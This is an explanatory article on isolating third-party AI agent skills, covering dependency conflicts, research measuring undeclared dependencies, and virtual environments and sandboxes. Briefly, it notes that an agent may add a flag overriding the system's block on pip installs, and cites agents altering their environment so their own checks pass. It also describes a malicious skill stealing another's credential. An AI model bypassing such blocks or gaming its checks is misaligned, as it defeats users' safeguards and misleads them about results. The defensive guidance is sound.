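# Isolating third-party agent skills: separate dependencies, separate state and sandboxes for untrusted code

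## What an agent skill is and what runs when it is used

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task needs it. An agent here is a language model that can read files and run commands. It works inside a host, a program such as Claude Code or Codex that gives it access to the installed skills and executes its commands. People might write skills for drafting a software team's release notes or analysing a laboratory's sequencing data, and they can publish the folders for strangers to install.

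Someone who installs a dozen skills has code and instructions from a dozen authors on one computer, usually under one user account. Well-meant skills can break each other by accident, for instance when they need different versions of the same library. Giving each skill its own libraries prevents that conflict, but a malicious skill can still read, change or send away whatever its code can reach. Preventing this requires limiting what the code can access. Both measures are called "isolation", so it is easy to set up one and believe the other is in place.

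Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code, launched them in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms have adopted the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and that there are 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installs. The last two figures come from skills.sh, a public registry, according to *Agent Skills*, Jones's post for the foundation about the donation. They presumably exclude skills that companies share only internally, and the number of installs doesn't show how often skills are used.

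On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the standard, along with its name and web domain, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded the year before. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals. Versioned releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills were then on a proposed roadmap. The foundation also took in OpenSandbox, Alibaba's platform for running AI code in confinement, as a separate project on the same day (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The skill format does not require a host to use OpenSandbox or any other sandbox.

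### The folder

Take an invented skill, P, which converts documents from one format to another. Its folder might look like this:

```
convert-documents/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── convert.py
├── references/
│   └── formats.md
└── assets/
    └── letterhead.docx
```

Only SKILL.md is required. It starts with a header of labelled fields, followed by the instructions as ordinary text. The three subfolders hold code the agent can run, documents it can consult, and material such as templates. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the header to include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The `license`, `compatibility`, `metadata` and `allowed-tools` fields are optional.

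None of the six fields is for listing software packages. The closest is `compatibility`, which holds up to 500 characters of free text where an author can note that a skill needs a certain version of Python or internet access. The specification says most skills do not need this field. It also advises that scripts should be self-contained or "clearly document dependencies". A dependency is anything a skill needs but does not contain. The project's validation tool checks only the header and the naming rules, so a skill that declares no dependencies can pass. P's author may have recorded the library that `convert.py` needs in the script, in the instructions, in a separate file or not at all.

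In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field lists the tools the model may use without asking permission during the turn that invokes the skill, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. It does not limit the skill to those tools, although it can look as if it does. Other hosts may ignore the field. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the standard specifies no enforcement for the field and that Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

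In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 skills that they maintain for research work. Of these, 105 contain scripts and 154 contain reference documents.

### One use, step by step

When a session starts, the host scans a few known folders for subfolders that contain a file named SKILL.md. Some of the skills it finds belong to the user and apply in every project, while others are stored inside the project the user has open. Downloading a stranger's repository can therefore bring in skills that the user never chose to install. For this reason, the Agent Skills guide for host developers suggests loading a project's skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted.

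The host then gives the model only the name and description of each skill. This saves space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can attend to at once, which is measured in tokens, or fragments of words. In the library of Kassis and colleagues, the median skill's name and description take up 67 tokens. Those of all 163 skills fill 7.1% of a 200,000-token window, while the full instruction files total 482,506 tokens and the reference documents about 2.5 million.

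Now the user asks for a report as a PDF. In most hosts, the model chooses a skill by comparing the request with the skills' descriptions, and here it judges that P fits. It does not use a rule or keyword match to decide. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) points out that the choice is probabilistic and that no compiler confirms that the right skill was triggered. The user can avoid this uncertainty by calling the skill by name, typically with a slash command.

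After the model picks P, the body of SKILL.md enters the context window. In some hosts, the model opens the file itself. In others, it calls a special tool that returns the text, and most of these hosts strip the header first, according to Agent Skills. When the header is stripped, the model runs the script without seeing any requirements that P's author wrote in the `compatibility` field.

A skill can run code even before the model reads its instructions. In Claude Code, an author can put a command in SKILL.md behind an exclamation mark, and the host runs it and inserts the output into the instructions. Anthropic's example is a harmless skill that inserts a list of the user's recent changes. Anthropic turns this feature off for skills that Claude Code downloads from a user's online account into an ordinary session on the user's machine, but it is normally on for skills in a local folder.

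The model then follows the instructions. It opens `formats.md` if the instructions point to it and the task needs it. It runs `convert.py` by sending a command to the shell, the program that executes typed commands, and gets back the script's output. The source code normally stays out of the context window, so the agent "sees a result without seeing what produced it", as Li and colleagues put it. The model can read a script before running it, but this isn't part of the normal process.

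P's instructions stay in the conversation after the PDF is finished. Agent Skills advises developers to preserve them when a host shortens a long session, because an agent that loses them continues without any visible error. If the user next asks for a chart, the model reads the charting skill's instructions while P's are still in the conversation.

### What happens when the script runs

The command starts a process, a running program with its own memory and, ordinarily, the rights of the user account that started it. Because `convert.py` is a Python script, that program is a Python interpreter, which reads the file and runs the code in it. One computer often has several versions of the interpreter.

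The script begins by importing modules, which are units of code that a program loads by name. People publish and install modules as packages, which have version numbers. A package and its module can have different names. For example, the package `beautifulsoup4` supplies the module `bs4`. To find a module, the interpreter searches its package environment, a directory of installed packages tied to that one interpreter. The usual example is a Python virtual environment, which normally holds one version of each package.

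Authors can control which version is installed by pinning a package to one exact version or a narrow range. A lockfile records the exact version, and usually the checksum, of every installed package, including the packages that other packages need, so that someone else can rebuild the same set.

A Python script can also list its own requirements in a comment block at the top. Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* recommends doing this and running the script with a tool called `uv`. The command `uv run scripts/convert.py` creates an isolated environment, installs the listed requirements and runs the script there. If SKILL.md says to run `python3 scripts/convert.py` instead, Python ignores the block and uses the packages already in its environment. The command in SKILL.md therefore determines whether P gets its own libraries or uses shared ones.

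None of this affects what the process may do to the computer. Li and colleagues contrast skills with ChatGPT Plugins, an OpenAI extension system from 2023 to 2024 whose code ran entirely on the plugin provider's servers. Where a skill's scripts run depends on the host. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API, but in Claude Code it runs with the user's full local privileges unless the user has turned on Claude Code's isolation.

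A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses, credentials and system functions that running code can access. The operating system can apply this limit directly to a process, or the process can run inside a container or virtual machine that provides it. A container is a group of processes that has its own file tree, and usually its own network, but shares the core of the computer's operating system.

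### Three skills on one machine

The example also includes two more invented skills, Q and R. P, the document converter, needs a library in a version below 2. Q draws charts and needs the same library in version 2 or above. R needs a secret key to call a web service.

Suppose the user has one Python environment for everything, and P works with version 1.9 of the library. When the user adds Q, the agent sees that Q's script needs a newer version and runs an install command that replaces 1.9 with version 2. Q works, but the next time the user converts a document, P either stops with an error or produces a slightly different document, which is worse because nobody notices. Python's standard installer, `pip`, doesn't warn about the conflict because it compares the requirements of installed packages, and a skill folder is not an installed package. Reinstalling 1.9 repairs P and breaks Q. P needs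 a version below 2 and Q needs at least 2, so no version works for both in one environment.

This is cross-skill interference, a change in what one skill does because another skill is present or has run. Libraries are only one cause. Destefanis counts two skills as coupled if one reads files that the other produces or if both use the same resource, which means that an edit to one may stop the other from working. P and Q might both write to a file called `output.json`, or their descriptions might overlap so much that the model uses one where the user wanted the other.

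R's problem is its key rather than a version conflict. Programs commonly receive such keys as environment variables, which are named values that a process inherits from the process that started it. (They are unrelated to package environments.) In the library of Kassis and colleagues, 29 of the 163 skills name a variable that looks like a credential. If the user starts the host with R's key set, the scripts of P and Q will ordinarily inherit it too, though neither needs it.

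### Why one measure does not do the other's work

Dependency isolation means giving each skill its own packages so that one skill's requirements cannot change the packages another skill uses. If P and Q need different versions of the same package, separate environments let each use the version it needs.

Suppose that Q's author, or someone who has taken over Q's repository, adds a few lines that read R's key and send it to a server abroad. Q's separate environment determines which copy of the library Q loads, but it does not prevent this theft. The process still runs as the same user, with the same inherited variables, readable files and network connection. The hostile code can even arrive through the environment, in one of the packages that Q's author chooses for the tool to install.

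A sandbox can stop the theft if it limits access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* argues that each limit fails without the other, because code with free use of the network can send out private keys, and code with free use of the file system can tamper with the machine until it gains network access. In Claude Code, when the user turns on the sandbox, the operating system applies both limits to shell commands and to every process they start. As of May 2026, the default settings let a sandboxed command read nearly the whole computer, but write only to the working directory and connect only to approved domains. Under those defaults, a hostile Q could still read a file that held R's key, and the network limit would have to stop Q from sending the key out.

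The same sandbox does little to help P. If P and Q share an environment in a directory where both may write, the sandbox permits Q's upgrade, and P breaks just as it did outside the sandbox. If the shared environment is read-only, P keeps working, but Q fails instead because it cannot install version 2.

Running each skill in its own container can both separate its dependencies and limit what its code can reach, because a container has its own packages and puts a boundary around the process. How well this works depends on the container's settings. If a user gives Q's container access to the whole home folder for convenience, Q's libraries stay separate, but its code can still reach the user's files.

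Both measures depend on knowing what a skill needs, and the format does not guarantee that anyone knows. Li and colleagues express the gap with two sets, where *A* is every action open to the agent and *D* is the actions that a skill declares. The specification does not require *D* to be complete or require a host to restrict the skill to it, so the skill can also take any action in *A* outside *D*. A user who sandboxes Q may be unable to tell whether the sandbox is too loose, because Q's author never had to write down what Q requires. The specification also does not require a skill to list its packages, so the user has to guess what to install for P.

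## Finding out what a skill depends on

Suppose the user opens P's folder to see what to install. The `compatibility` line in the header of SKILL.md lists Python 3.11. Halfway down the instructions, a troubleshooting tip gives a `pip install` command for the library, with no version. The script `convert.py` imports the library and starts a separate conversion program, which isn't mentioned in the header or the instructions. The folder contains no warning that version 2 of the library breaks P. The author may not have known, since version 2 may have come out after P did.

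Public skills have similarly scattered requirements. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dependencies on software packages, other skills and outside services. A service might be a web API or an MCP server, a program that gives agents tools or data through the Model Context Protocol standard. Evidence of any of these dependencies can appear in the header, the prose or the code.

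### Where authors record requirements

Because the format has no standard field for dependencies, skill authors improvise. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports an audit of 549 public skills from two repositories, none of which had a `dependencies` field in its header. Of the 526 skills that came with files besides SKILL.md, only 21 named every one by its exact path. In 67 skills, some links led outside the skill's folder, so a user who copies only that folder may leave linked files behind.

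The `compatibility` line is more common in some collections. In the library by Kassis and colleagues, 116 of 163 skills have one. The line is free text, so a program cannot reliably turn it into a list of things to install.

Some hosts have added their own fields. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent host, lets authors list required environment variables and packages under `metadata` in the header. For Codex, OpenAI's *Build skills* tells authors to declare a required MCP server in a separate file, `agents/openai.yaml`. Codex can then install and connect the server automatically, according to OpenAI's *Customization*. Other hosts don't have to read these declarations, and small mistakes can disable them even in the intended host. Kassis and colleagues, who use host-specific fields in 25 of their skills, warn contributors that writing the fields in the wrong data format silently turns off the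 checks and the delivery of keys.

Programs more conventionally list the packages they need in a file called a manifest. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied all 48,682 skills on the public registry ClawHub in March 2026. Although 44.3% of the skills contained code, most had no manifest. The researchers could scan only 3,188 skills for vulnerable packages, because their scanner needed a Python requirements file or a lockfile from npm, the main package system for JavaScript. Of the 4,259 npm skills, 69.6% had no lockfile, compared with fewer than 10% of mainstream npm projects.

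A manifest can also list far too much. The command `pip freeze` prints every package in a Python environment, so anyone who installs from that list also gets packages the skill never uses. Li, Guo and colleagues found 1,350 exact pins to package versions with known security flaws, and 1,158 of them came from `pip freeze` lists that five authors had published. One author had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills.

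Skills without scripts can need packages too. Agent Skills suggests putting one-off commands directly in the instructions, such as `npx eslint@9 --fix .`, which downloads a JavaScript package and runs it. It recommends pinning the version in such commands and stating prerequisites like "Requires Node.js 18+" in SKILL.md. An inventory of only the `scripts` folder would miss these dependencies, along with most of the risky install instructions that Li, Guo and colleagues counted, such as commands that download a script and immediately run it. They estimated that 910 skills had such an instruction in SKILL.md and only 40 had one in a separate install script.

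### How much goes undeclared

Jia and colleagues measured the gap on a much larger scale. On 6 June 2026, the registry SkillsMP, which indexes public skills on GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills, and the researchers downloaded 1,434,046 of them. More than 99% had a name and a description. Only 20.12% gave a version, and 1.40% had a field such as `dependencies` or `requires`. Yet they found at least one direct dependency in 36.60% of the skills.

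| Direct dependency | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outside service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| Software package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |

Even if every skill with a dependency field really had a dependency, those fields would cover fewer than 4% of the skills with dependencies. The table also shows that more skills depend on a service than on a package. A package environment can't supply a web service, so the user has to provide the connection, and often a key, separately.

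### Recovering dependencies from prose and code

To get these numbers, Jia and colleagues built a program called SkillDepAnalyzer (SDA). It first collects clues by reading the header as structured data, then searching the rest of the document for install commands, dependency fields and mentions of packages, skills or services.

SDA then grades each clue, because a package name can mean different things in different places. An install command or a manifest entry is strong evidence, so SDA records the package as a dependency. If a name appears only in prose, SDA looks it up in the package registry and accepts the package only if the name matches exactly and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. Otherwise, SDA keeps the clue as an annotation, not a dependency. P's `pip install` line would count as a dependency, while a remark that another library produces prettier tables should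 end up as an annotation.

SDA links each accepted clue to a package, a skill or a service. Many skills share a name, so it also looks for a matching repository or file path. For services, it records signs of use, such as an API address or the name of an MCP server.

The last stage is recursive. For each package, SDA finds that package's own dependencies, using the local environment if there is one and the package registry if not. For each skill, it finds the most likely match, analyses that skill in the same way and adds the results. It keeps a list of the skills it has visited so that it does not loop endlessly when two skills refer to each other. It stops at services because it cannot inspect them.

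The result is a SkillBOM, a machine-readable inventory based on the software bill of materials (SBOM), which companies use to list a program's components. A SkillBOM treats skills as components in their own right and can record that a skill uses a service. It can import and export the two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, so existing audit tools can process it.

### How accurate the analyzer is

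For the main accuracy test, two researchers independently listed the dependencies in 500 skill documents. They agreed on 1,581 and settled 11 disputes by discussion, which gave an answer key of 1,586 dependencies. Jia and colleagues then compared SDA with five ordinary SBOM tools and a language model, DeepSeek-v4-pro.

They scored each tool by precision, the share of its listed dependencies that were real, and recall, the share of the real dependencies that it listed. F1 combines the two:

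F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SDA had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.98, so roughly one in twelve of the dependencies it listed was wrong, and it missed one real dependency in fifty. Its F1 was 2 × 0.92 × 0.98 / 1.90, or about 0.95. A tool that listed every word in SKILL.md would have nearly perfect recall, but its precision and F1 would be close to zero.

| Tool | Precision, packages | Recall, packages | F1, packages | F1, all dependencies |
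|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SDA | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ScanCode | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ORT | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Syft | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Cdxgen | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The last column makes the SBOM tools look worse than they are. They don't look for skills or services, and packages made up only 27.5% of the answer key, so even a perfect package tool would have scored about 0.43. Comparing results on packages alone is fairer, and SDA still has a large lead. The SBOM tools rely on manifests and lockfiles, which most skills lack.

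DeepSeek often listed things that were related to a skill but not required, and it missed skills that the text referred to only by a path. These results come from one model with one fixed prompt. An agent that could open files and check its guesses against a package registry, as SDA does, might do considerably better.

SDA may also do somewhat worse outside the test. The researchers chose the 500 documents to include plenty of dependencies, about three per document, whereas SDA found none in nearly two-thirds of all skills. False entries could make up a larger share of its results when many more documents mention packages only in passing. The answer key covers what each skill document expresses, so missing a dependency that only a separate script reveals, like P's conversion program, would presumably not have lowered the score.

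### Dependencies that come through other skills

A user who reads SKILL.md carefully can still miss most of what a skill depends on. Jia and colleagues' most extreme example is a skill called `windows-95-web-designer`, which declares no packages and depends directly on three other skills. Those skills refer to further skills, which have packages of their own. Following every link leads to 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages. Of the total, 1,935 are indirect dependencies, an average of 645 for each direct one.

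Designing a web page would probably use only a small part of the 1,754 packages. The total is large because the skill coordinates a workflow by handing parts of it to other skills, and Jia and colleagues include optional dependencies in their count. Installing everything in advance would be wasteful, but someone who read only the top-level skill would conclude that it needed no packages.

Most skills are much simpler, with a median ratio of indirect to direct dependencies of 0.5, although the ratio reaches 130.5 at the 99th percentile. Across the whole collection, when a skill depends on an npm package, it inherits that package from another skill 71.87% of the time, compared with 73.33% for packages from PyPI, the main Python registry. The npm package `rimraf`, which deletes folders, is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it.

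These links are harder to follow because names don't reliably identify skills. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other, and nearly all of these namesakes have different contents. If P's instructions call for a skill named `pdf-tools`, an inventory that records only that name could lead the user to the wrong package list or to a stranger's code. The inventory also needs the skill's repository and path.

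Some skills also depend on each other in loops, and 30.41% of the skills with dependencies lead to at least one loop. One suite for handling Bitcoin transactions has 140 skills that refer to one another, so a user who wants one of them should probably check the whole suite.

Some warning signs appear only in a skill's dependencies. Jia and colleagues found 194 skills that either matched a publicly reported malicious skill or led to one. For 26 of these (13.40%), the only connection was through a dependency. They also searched for six kinds of suspicious pattern, such as instructions to run downloaded code or send out credentials. For most kinds, between 60% and 78% of the affected skills had the pattern only in a dependency.

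The highest figure is for `axios`, a JavaScript library for web requests that attackers had compromised. Of the 3,413 skills that led to it, 3,345 did so only through dependencies. Depending on `axios` does not necessarily mean installing a compromised version. The danger comes from install commands that don't pin a version, because they fetch whichever version is available at the time. Jia and colleagues treat all these matches as reasons to look more closely and confirmed only some by hand. In one repository they found copies of `clawhub1`, a known malicious skill, that other skills there could still bring in, and they reported the problem to the developers.

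### Checking and repairing at install time

Listing a skill's dependencies helps little unless they are also installed. In *SkVM*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used two tasks to test what happens when a required library is missing. Two Qwen models succeeded in only 33% to 67% of runs and produced two to four times as much output while trying workarounds that failed. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded, but it produced 56% to 69% more output because it had to find the problem and install the library itself. Newer models probably recover more often, but diagnosing the problem still takes effort.

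SkVM does this work at installation, as part of adapting a skill to the user's model, host and machine before its first use. In a step called environment binding, it lists the libraries, command-line tools and system services that the skill appears to need. It then checks for each one with a simple command such as `pip show`, which reports on an installed Python package. If something is missing, SkVM examines the machine more closely to work out how to supply it. It then writes a script that checks the dependencies and repairs them if necessary, and runs that script each time before loading the full skill. The script is meant to be safe to run repeatedly and to change nothing when the dependencies are already in place.

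This brought scores, output and running times for all three models back to the level of a complete environment, which is a good result, but the tests covered only two tasks.

If the repair script fails, or the environment has changed, SkVM passes the problem to the model along with the script's output. The model may then complete the task, but it must improvise again, with only the error messages to work from.

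A repair that works for one skill can break another. Chen and colleagues check whether the machine meets one skill's needs, but do not describe giving each skill its own packages. Repair scripts for P and Q could keep replacing each other's version of the library.

Repairs during a task can also hide a fault. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a study of failures that skills cause, attributes five cases (4.0%) to a package or other component that the skill called for but that did not work. In another eight (6.4%), the skill indirectly led the agent to change its environment, such as the installed versions or the working directory. The agent's own check then passed in the changed environment, but the result had to work in one where those conditions did not hold.

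### Profiling a skill and watching it run

SDA and SkVM focus on what a skill needs to work. To sandbox a skill, the user also has to know what it will touch. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected this kind of information on roughly a million skills for *SkillsVote*, a system for choosing and improving skills. They had Claude Code read each skill's whole folder, including the scripts, with tools that could search and read files but not run anything.

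The resulting profile records the operating systems a skill supports and any special privileges, command-line tools, environment variables and MCP servers it needs. It also records whether the skill only reads, writes inside the user's project, or changes the system, and whether it works offline, uses the open internet, or needs a login or key. More skills wrote to the project or the system than only read. The profile has no field for library versions, so it would not reveal the conflict between P and Q. A SkillBOM could reveal it only if someone had recorded the version limits.

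The surest way to find a skill's undeclared dependencies is to run it and see what it uses. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) does this for software written by AI agents, and the method would work equally well for a skill's scripts. The study compares the packages the agent declared, the packages present after a successful installation, and the packages used in a real run. It identifies the last set with `strace`, a Linux tool that logs a program's requests to the operating system, including requests to open files.

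*D*, *I* and *U* denote these sets of declared, installed and used packages. Hidden dependencies are packages that the code needs but nobody declared (in *U* but not in *D*). Phantom dependencies are packages that somebody declared but the run did not need (in *D* but not in *U*). Packages that are installed but not used (in *I* but not in *U*) are bloat. The long `pip freeze` lists on ClawHub are probably mostly phantom dependencies.

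A log covers only what happened in one run. If the user traces P while it makes a PDF, a package that P loads only for spreadsheets will look like a phantom, and if the user deletes it, P will fail on the next spreadsheet. The user should trace each kind of job that matters before removing anything.

Tracing also means running a stranger's code before knowing what it does. Li, Guo and colleagues ran their sampled skills in a sandbox with fake credentials and blocked outgoing connections. A user can do the same with R. R's call to the web service will fail, but the log can still show which server R tried to reach, and the real key is never at risk.

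### An inventory for P, Q and R

A careful user would start by reading the whole folder, including any host-specific fields, and then follow references to other skills. After that comes a traced run of each typical job. For the three example skills, the notes might look like this:

| | P, converts documents | Q, draws charts | R, calls a web service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Repository, path and exact revision | Repository, path and exact revision | Repository, path and exact revision |
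| Packages | The library, below version 2; 1.9 works | The library, version 2 or above | None found |
| Other programs | Python 3.11 and a conversion program | Python | Python |
| Other skills | None found | None found | None found |
| Network, once installed | None seen | None seen | One server |
| Credentials | None | None | One key, in an environment variable |
| Reads | The user's document and `letterhead.docx` | The user's data file | The text of the request |
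| Writes | The converted document and `output.json` | The chart and `output.json` | None seen |
| Evidence | Script, traced run and a failed test with version 2 | Instructions and traced run | Script and traced run |
| Still unknown | Whether other formats need more packages | Whether a future version 3 will work | What the service does with the data |

The table uses "none found" and "none seen" instead of "none" because an inspection can miss things. A user who read only SKILL.md, for example, would have missed P's conversion program. The exact revision matters because an update can change what belongs in any other row.

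The table shows that P and Q clash over both the library and `output.json`. According to the network row, only R has a known reason to contact a server, so the user can set the sandbox to block P and Q from the network once their packages are installed. If Q then tries to connect, the user should find out why before allowing it.

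## Giving each skill its own package environment

P needs the library below version 2, and Q needs version 2 or above. Call the library `lib` and suppose that its published versions are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The versions each skill can use form two sets, *A(P)* and *A(Q)*:

A(P) = {1.8, 1.9}

A(Q) = {2.0, 2.1}

A(P) ∩ A(Q) = ∅

The sets have no version in common, so P and Q can't share a Python environment, which normally holds one version of `lib`. Someone must either rewrite one of the skills or create a second environment.

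### What happens in each order of installation

A Python environment can hold only one version of `lib` because `pip`, Python's installer, copies the package's files into a single folder in the `site-packages` directory. To install version 2.1, `pip` first removes version 1.9.

Suppose Q's install command is `pip install "lib>=2"`. The result then depends on the order and on whether P's command includes a limit:

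| Order | P's install command | Version at the end | Skill that works |
|---|---|---:|---|
| P, then Q | `pip install "lib<2"` | 2.1 | Q |
| Q, then P | `pip install "lib<2"` | 1.9 | P |
| P, then Q | `pip install lib` | 2.1 | Q |
| Q, then P | `pip install lib` | 2.1 | Q |

If both commands include version limits, the skill the user sets up last works and the other breaks. But the only install command in P's actual instructions has no version limit. In an empty environment, it fetches 2.1, and P fails even without Q. If Q is already installed, `pip` finds a version of `lib`, reports that the requirement is satisfied and changes nothing. In either case, running the command again doesn't repair P, and a separate environment wouldn't help unless the user adds the missing limit.

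`pip` can catch the conflict if one command includes both limits. According to pip's user guide, version 20.2 and earlier used the first requirement they found for a package and could install a version that another package ruled out. pip's *Providing an override to install packages with conflicting dependencies* describes how the newer resolver, the part of `pip` that chooses versions, refuses such a combination. But an agent usually sets up P and Q on different days with different commands, and `pip` gives no warning because it has no record of what a skill folder requires.

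Two skills can also clash over a package that neither one lists. Q's charting package might need version 2 of NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, while P's conversion package works only with version 1. A skill that needs Python 3.11 also can't share an environment with one that needs 3.13.

### Why npm has fewer of these conflicts

JavaScript packages can often avoid the problem. Suppose P and Q were npm packages in the same project. npm could arrange the files like this:

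```
node_modules/
├── lib/                 (version 2.1)
├── draw-charts/
└── convert-documents/
    └── node_modules/
        └── lib/         (version 1.9)
```

When a file imports `lib`, the JavaScript runtime Node.js looks for a `node_modules` folder beside that file, then in each folder above it. It finds version 1.9 first for P's code and 2.1 for Q's. Python searches one list of directories for the whole program and keeps one module of each name in memory, so it has no equivalent of the inner folder.

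Nesting works only if P and Q have their own package folders. If both are loose scripts that use the same top-level `node_modules`, installing version 2.1 there replaces 1.9, just as in Python. Some packages, such as plugins that extend a library, also have to share a single copy of that library, and npm can fail to find a version that suits them all.

### Conflicts in a real collection

The best evidence that skills conflict comes from the library of 163 research skills that Kassis and colleagues maintain. They chose not to install the skills' scientific packages in one shared environment because some of the requirements contradict each other. Ten skills need an older Python interpreter than the project itself uses, and certain pairs of skills conflict over NumPy, Zarr (which stores large arrays), lxml (which reads XML) and Transformers (which runs machine-learning models).

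The maintainers keep a requirements file with an entry for each of the 105 skills that have scripts. When they test a skill, their test runner builds a fresh environment from that skill's entry and deletes the environment afterwards. The runner uses `uv`, which can also run self-contained scripts, and fetches packages from PyPI.

That method doesn't work for every dependency. The runner lists 18 that it cannot get from PyPI or cannot install on the hosted machine where the tests run. They include development kits available only on GitHub, packages from the conda-forge collection, packages for Nvidia graphics processors and one that needs a local copy of MATLAB, a commercial program. All of these can be installed elsewhere, so the count reflects the limits of one test setup. But a user who gives every skill a Python virtual environment may still have some skills that don't run.

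Kassis and colleagues don't list the conflicting pairs or say how many there are, so the conflict rate is unknown. Scientific packages also tend to have large compiled components and strict version requirements, so a collection of email-writing skills would presumably have fewer conflicts. But one team maintains this library and wrote most of it. If that team couldn't make all its skills compatible, a user who collects skills from a dozen unrelated authors shouldn't expect those skills to be compatible.

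Some authors avoid the problem by using no third-party packages. The library's skill for validating laboratory methods uses only Python's standard library, and its scripts calculate the statistical distributions themselves. This makes sense for small jobs, but code that replaces a well-tested package can introduce errors.

### Choosing a kind of environment

There are several ways to give a skill its own packages, and they separate different amounts of the software underneath:

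| Method | Packages | Interpreter | System libraries and other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual environment | Separate | Uses one already on the machine | Shared |
| Requirements inside the script, run with `uv` | Separate | `uv` can download the right version | Shared |
| Conda environment | Separate | Separate | Separate where conda has a package for them |
| Container image | Separate | Separate | Separate, except for the core of the operating system |
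| Copies bundled with the skill | Separate | Shared | Shared |

Q needs only Python packages, so a virtual environment or a self-contained script is enough. P also needs a conversion program, which a virtual environment usually can't supply. The user can install that program for the whole machine if no other skill needs a different version. Otherwise P needs a conda environment or a container. R needs no packages and can run with any suitable interpreter.

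### Setting up a virtual environment

On macOS or Linux, the user could set up and run P like this:

```
python3.11 -m venv ~/skill-envs/convert-documents
~/skill-envs/convert-documents/bin/python -m pip install "lib<2"
~/skill-envs/convert-documents/bin/python scripts/convert.py report.md
```

The commands create an environment for Python 3.11, install `lib` in it and run P's script with that environment's interpreter. Q gets a separate directory and the version constraint `lib>=2`. Installing a package can run code from it, so an untrusted skill's install command should also run inside the sandbox.

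Calling an environment's interpreter by its full path works whether or not the environment is active. Tutorials usually recommend activating the environment instead, which makes `python` refer to its interpreter, but only in the current shell. Some hosts start a new shell for every command, so an environment that the agent activates in one command may be inactive in the next.

The agent also has to use that path, but P's SKILL.md may contain an instruction to run `python3 scripts/convert.py`. The user can edit the instruction, but an update may overwrite the edit. A short launcher script outside the skill's folder and a note in the user's own standing instructions to the agent will survive updates. Keeping the environment outside the skill's folder also protects it from updates. The environment's directory name should also include the author or repository, because many public skills share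 names.

Once P works, the user should record the exact package versions. In P's own environment, `pip freeze` lists only the packages installed for P, without their checksums. pip's *Dependency Resolution* recommends using a separate tool, `pip-tools`, to make a lockfile during development, so that `pip` doesn't have to work out the versions again at each installation.

Finally, the user can set the environment variable `PIP_REQUIRE_VIRTUALENV` to `true`, which prevents `pip` from installing anything outside a virtual environment. Many Linux distributions already stop `pip` from changing the system's Python, but their error message shows an option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish a task may add it.

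### Putting the requirements inside the script

With a self-contained script, the user doesn't have to create an environment by hand. P's author could begin `convert.py` with this block:

```
# /// script
# requires-python = ">=3.11,<3.12"
# dependencies = ["lib<2"]
# ///
```

When the agent runs the script through `uv`, `uv` can also download the right interpreter, and it caches the finished environment. `pipx`, an older tool, can also read the dependency list. Agent Skills recommends adding version limits and creating a lockfile with `uv lock --script`, but its own example lists only `"beautifulsoup4"`, with no limit. This keeps the script's packages separate from those of other skills, but the script may get a newer version on the next machine, which is how P would break.

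If an author has left out the limits, the skill's date can help. `uv` has an `exclude-newer` setting that ignores packages published after a chosen date. Someone who knows only that P worked in March could set it to March and get the versions available then. This is a reasonable first guess, but the old versions may have security flaws that later releases fixed.

Plain `python3` ignores the block, so the script must run through `uv`. Astral, the company behind `uv`, documents a first line that makes the operating system start the script with `uv` when someone runs the file directly. A host can also do this automatically. For example, skill-mcp, a small server that offers skills to agents, detects the block and uses `uv run`. If other hosts did the same, the skill author's choice of command would matter much less.

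A single environment for the whole skill is safer when its scripts pass data to each other. In the library of Kassis and colleagues, the median skill with scripts has four script files. If each is a separate program with its own dependency block, the author has to keep four lists consistent, and one script may write a file with version 1.9 of a package that the next reads with version 2.1.

Other languages have similar features, but the surrounding folders can change how they behave. Bun, a JavaScript runtime, normally installs missing packages automatically, but if there is a `node_modules` directory anywhere above the script, it uses the packages there instead. A skill can therefore work in an empty folder and fail inside the user's project. Ruby scripts can also list their packages, but Agent Skills warns that a `Gemfile` (Ruby's usual package list) in the working directory can interfere.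 Deno, another JavaScript runtime, lets each import specify a version, although packages with compiled parts may not work.

### Conda environments and containers

Conda, a package manager that many scientists use, creates environments that can contain Python packages, the Python interpreter, compiled libraries and programs written in other languages. If conda-forge carries P's conversion program, the user can install it with `lib` in P's environment and keep both out of Q's. Programs in a conda environment still use the machine's graphics drivers and operating system kernel.

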